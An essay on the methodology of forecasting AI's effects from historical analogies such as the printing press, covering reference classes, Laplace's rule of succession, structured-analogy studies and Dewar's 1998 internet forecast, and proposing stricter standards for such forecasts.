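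In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people in these debates had stretched Kahneman and Lovallo's term "outside view" to cover almost anything. He had heard them use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The other methods can be reasonable, but they lack the reputation that reference classes have earned for predicting things like construction budgets. For example, Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents in one influential survey on human-level AI came from conferences the pollsters had run themselves.

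Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. He treats an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because it can have fewer cases and looser similarities. One reviewer of his post replied that the old term still usefully distinguishes looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms. That may be so, but saying "I'm comparing AI with printing" gives the listener much more to check than saying "on the outside view".

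A reference class is weak if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. A new road wouldn't stand out in a list of 172 roads, but AI stands out from the press, the telegraph and radio because it can write messages as well as carry them.

In 2026, critics of the arguments about AI risk complained that this kind of reply had made "AI is different" a premise that no evidence could count against. Whenever someone cites a base rate, they said, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would be an exception, which nobody can check because no such system exists yet. They added that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so people who predict an unprecedented technology from first principles should expect to do worse. Their opponents replied that history is a fair guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but they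 saw no reason to conclude that AI can't take over all intellectual work just because electricity and television didn't.

The critics are right that "AI is different" isn't enough by itself. It becomes a useful argument when someone names the difference and says which step of the mechanism it changes and what observation would show they are wrong. "AI systems will carry out long plans without human help" passes this test because we can observe whether they do.

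The point about the archives is also good, but it counts against both sides. A base rate for how often technologies cause wars depends on exactly the causal judgments that historians can't agree on. People can, however, predict some things they can't explain. Because an insurance company has records of many thousands of house fires, it can predict next year's number quite accurately while investigators are still arguing about what started several of last year's.

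### Five technologies and Laplace's rule

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that AI will help to cause a major war. She chooses five earlier communication technologies: printing, the telegraph, radio, television and the internet. To turn a count into a probability, she uses the rule of succession, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *s* out of *n* past cases had the outcome, the chance that the next one will have it is

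(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every underlying frequency from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the outcome and one without, so a few cases never produce a forecast of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

She then has to decide whether to code each technology as a cause of major war. A strict historian might count none, because Europeans fought each other constantly with or without new ways of communicating. Another might count printing, because of the Reformation. A third might add the telegraph, because Bismarck helped provoke the war of 1870 by publishing a shortened telegram that insulted the French, and radio, because the Nazi government used it to prepare Germans for war. The table also shows what happens if she adds five technologies that nobody blames for a war, such as the telephone, the typewriter,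 carbon paper, the photocopier and the fax machine.

| Technologies coded as causes of major war | Forecast from five technologies | Forecast from ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 = 14% | 1/12 = 8% |
| One | 2/7 = 29% | 2/12 = 17% |
| Three | 4/7 = 57% | 4/12 = 33% |

The three historians' answers range from 14 to 57 percent because they mean different things by "cause", even though they might agree about every date and document. Adding technologies that had little effect also lowers the forecast by nearly half. People who list communication technologies from memory tend to think of the ones that changed the world, so they leave out most of the ones that had little effect.

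Even the 14 percent comes from the rule rather than from history, because the formula starts at 1/2 with no cases and the five cases without a war only lower that figure. The rule also treats the cases as separate trials, but the Nazis used printing and the telegraph as well as radio, so one war could be counted three times, once for each technology.

### The effect is what carries over

A more serious problem is that the forecaster may be counting the wrong thing. Suppose that 40 percent of the patients in an intensive care ward die after receiving a drug, while 50 percent of similar patients die without it. The 40 percent mostly reflects how ill the patients were, so it doesn't show how many healthy people would die after taking the drug. At best, a doctor can use the drug's effect on these patients to predict its effect on healthy people, and only if it works the same way in both groups.

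We make the same mistake if we count the inventions that were followed by a war. In the earlier made-up numbers for the wars of religion, printing raised the chance of a major war from 62 to 82 percent. Most of that 82 percent reflects how often rulers fought in those centuries. Suppose the chance of a major war in some future period would be 5 percent without AI, and that AI has the same effect as printing. "The same effect" could still mean several things.

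| How printing raised the chance of war from 62% to 82% | Chance of war with AI |
|---|---|
| It added 20 percentage points | 25% |
| It made existing quarrels about a third more likely to end in war | 7% |
| It created a new source of war, which broke the peace in just over half of the cases where there would have been peace | 55% |
| It split a dominant church, and there is no such church to split now | 5% |

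To tell which of the four descriptions applies to AI, a forecaster has to know how printing made war more likely. Better numbers for the sixteenth century wouldn't settle it, because all four descriptions fit the same change from 62 to 82 percent.

### How well have analogies done?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, that difference could be luck, but there is no sign that the experts knew more when they were confident.

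Green and Armstrong also tested a method they call structured analogies. As Green describes it in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, rates how similar each one is to the new conflict, and matches its outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't adjust it at the end. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 60 percent of those from experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Having experts work together didn't improve the results.

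An improvement from 32 to 46 percent is useful, though the forecasts were still wrong more often than right. The experts who reached 60 percent may simply have known more about such conflicts. The task was also much easier than predicting the effects of AI, because the experts chose between a few possible decisions, and someone already knew which was correct.

Green and Armstrong later applied the method to public alarm about global warming, with much worse results. They asked people with different views to suggest earlier alarms, kept the 26 that met their criteria, coded the outcomes, and planned to derive the forecast by a fixed rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the plan but not the execution. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and,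 as far as he knew, causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had coded the warnings about it as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home prevents cancer.

A reader of Gelman's blog noticed that the researchers had coded none of the 26 alarms as accurate. By Laplace's rule, the next alarm would then have a 1 in 28 chance of being accurate, or about 4 percent. Coding radon alone as accurate would raise this to 7 percent. The forecast depended on which alarms the researchers had included and how they had coded them, even though the last step followed a fixed rule.

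Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record even without analogies. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of them accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent. They correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, but they also predicted that people would hibernate for months. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit, which a generous reader could call correct whatever happened.

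### A forecast of the internet from printing

The closest precedent for today's predictions about AI is a forecast of the internet's effects that also drew on the history of printing. James Dewar, of the American policy research organization RAND, made it in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998). He called his argument "speculation of the highest order" and said it came from four weeks of work. He reasoned that the press first let one person reach many, and that networked computers first let many people reach many others. He thought nothing in between had changed communication as much, so he expected the internet's effects to be about as large as those of the press.

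| What Dewar expected in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2010, half of US households would have a computer and 30 percent would be online | About 70 percent were online by 2010 |
| Copyright would not work on computer networks | Illegal copying spread widely, but copyright survived, and streaming services pay for licenses |
| Cultural changes could be as profound as those in Europe between 1450 and 1650 | Large changes, but he gave no measure |
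| Unintended consequences would dominate | Probably, but he gave no way to count them |
| The full effects would take decades to appear | Too early to say after 28 years |

His number for 2010 was less than half the true figure. He had chosen a cautious estimate to show that even a modest internet would be permanent, so the error helped his case. But the number came from trends in computing, not from printing, and his prediction about copyright came largely from an essay about digital technology. Only the last three predictions in the table depended on printing, and none of them could easily have turned out false.

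Some of his less formal suggestions look very good. Three years before Wikipedia began, he described reference works that large groups would write together and update constantly. He also expected search tools to matter as much as indexes had for printed books. He got these ideas by watching what people already did online, such as compiling shared lists of answers to common questions. The history of printing may have helped him decide where to look.

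Dewar's method made it hard for the analogy to fail. He searched "aggressively" for parallels, counted each new one as strengthening the conclusion, and allowed parallels to contradict each other. He relied mainly on Eisenstein for his account of printing's effects, though he acknowledged that other historians found some of her claims controversial.

The weakest part was Dewar's advice that governments leave the internet unregulated. He thought the countries that regulated printing least had gained the most, and he cited Islamic empires that suppressed the press, though later research has made the story of that suppression much less certain. He also passed over England, where the government licensed books for most of the seventeenth century. Newton's *Principia* came out under that system, and England hardly fell behind. Dewar admitted that Eisenstein had explored the harm printing did less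 than any other area, and without an account of that harm he couldn't say whether regulating printing was a mistake.

Dewar later returned to the subject with Ang in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*. They still found Eisenstein useful for thinking about internet policy, but they emphasized how hard it is to make policy under such serious uncertainty.

### Standards for a better forecast

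A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by writing down the rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out, and by asking somebody else to code the outcomes. The rule should be broad enough to include technologies that had only modest effects. "Inventions that transformed society" isn't a good rule, because it selects cases by their outcome.

When historians disagree about a case, the forecaster should run the calculation with each serious view and report the whole range. Averaging the 14, 29 and 57 percent in the Laplace example would give 33 percent, which looks more precise than the range but hides the disagreement. The average would also change if someone added a fourth historian's view.

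A forecaster should describe the mechanism step by step, state the conditions under which it operates, and check whether those conditions hold for AI. She should also say what period the forecast covers, and either use the same period for the past cases or explain why not. Finally, she should name something people could observe by a certain date that would show whether she was wrong.

### Testing a forecast of war over AI

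Jedlička makes a more cautious version of the claim that AI will lead to large-scale organized violence, as printing helped lead to the Thirty Years' War.

To choose cases, the forecaster could take every technology since 1400 that cut the cost or time of copying or sending a page of text by at least 90% within fifty years. This would include printing and the telegraph, but also the photocopier and email. She should then report printing's contribution to the Thirty Years' War as a range. Peter Wilson, who explains the war mainly by the Holy Roman Empire's constitution, would be at the low end. Historians who think printed news helped cause the war by making people expect it would be at the high end.

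Cheap pamphlets helped to create rival churches, rulers took sides, and war became more likely where neither side could feel safe while the other controlled the government. For AI to lead to war in the same way, people would first have to form lasting camps around it, and then one camp would have to use the government against the other. People could protest against AI or sabotage it without either of these happening.

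The time scale is also a problem. The Thirty Years' War began 163 years after Gutenberg's Bible. LEAP asked its experts for forecasts to the end of 2040, about 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. So the claim depends on AI's effects arriving about nine times as fast as printing's did. There may well be a reason to expect that, but it would have to come from evidence about AI.

After these changes, the claim might read: "By the end of 2040, fighting between organized groups whose main demands concern AI will kill at least 1,000 people in one country in a single year." This is much narrower than the original, and the history of printing is little help in estimating its probability. But shortly before the war that began in 1618, Archduke Ferdinand was giving new posts only to Catholics, so if governments began choosing officials by their attitude to AI, the forecaster would have a reason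 to raise her estimate.

### Would any technology qualify?

Standards this strict could leave a forecaster with no cases at all, depending on the outcome being predicted. There are good records of how quickly households adopted earlier inventions. Dewar notes, for example, that telephones took 75 years to reach half of American homes. Someone who wants to predict how fast people will start using AI at home can build a reasonable class from such records, though AI may spread faster because people can use it on devices they already own. For effects on war or religion, a forecaster can usually justify only a range so wide that it barely narrows down the answer.

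One argument for looser standards is that a poor reference class only has to beat the alternative. In Green and Armstrong's test, the alternative was expert judgment that was hardly better than chance. People who do well in forecasting tournaments benefit from starting with a reference class, even though they also have to choose between many. This is a good argument for questions that are answered within a few months or years, because forecasters can learn which kinds of classes tend to work. Nobody has had that practice predicting a technology's effects over fifty years.

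Other people think that analogies can only suggest hypotheses. That is about right for a single case like printing, but a hypothesis is useful if someone tests it. Rubin, Dittmar and Seabold did this for printing by comparing hundreds of cities instead of treating Europe as one case. Researchers could do the same with AI. If cheap text helps challengers against established authorities, as it seems to have helped Luther, then new political parties should gain more votes in districts that adopted AI early than in similar districts that adopted it late. This comparison would miss any effect that AI has on all the districts at once, just as the studies of German cities missed effects that printing had on all of them. But it would measure AI's effects directly, so nobody would have to decide how closely AI resembles a printing press.
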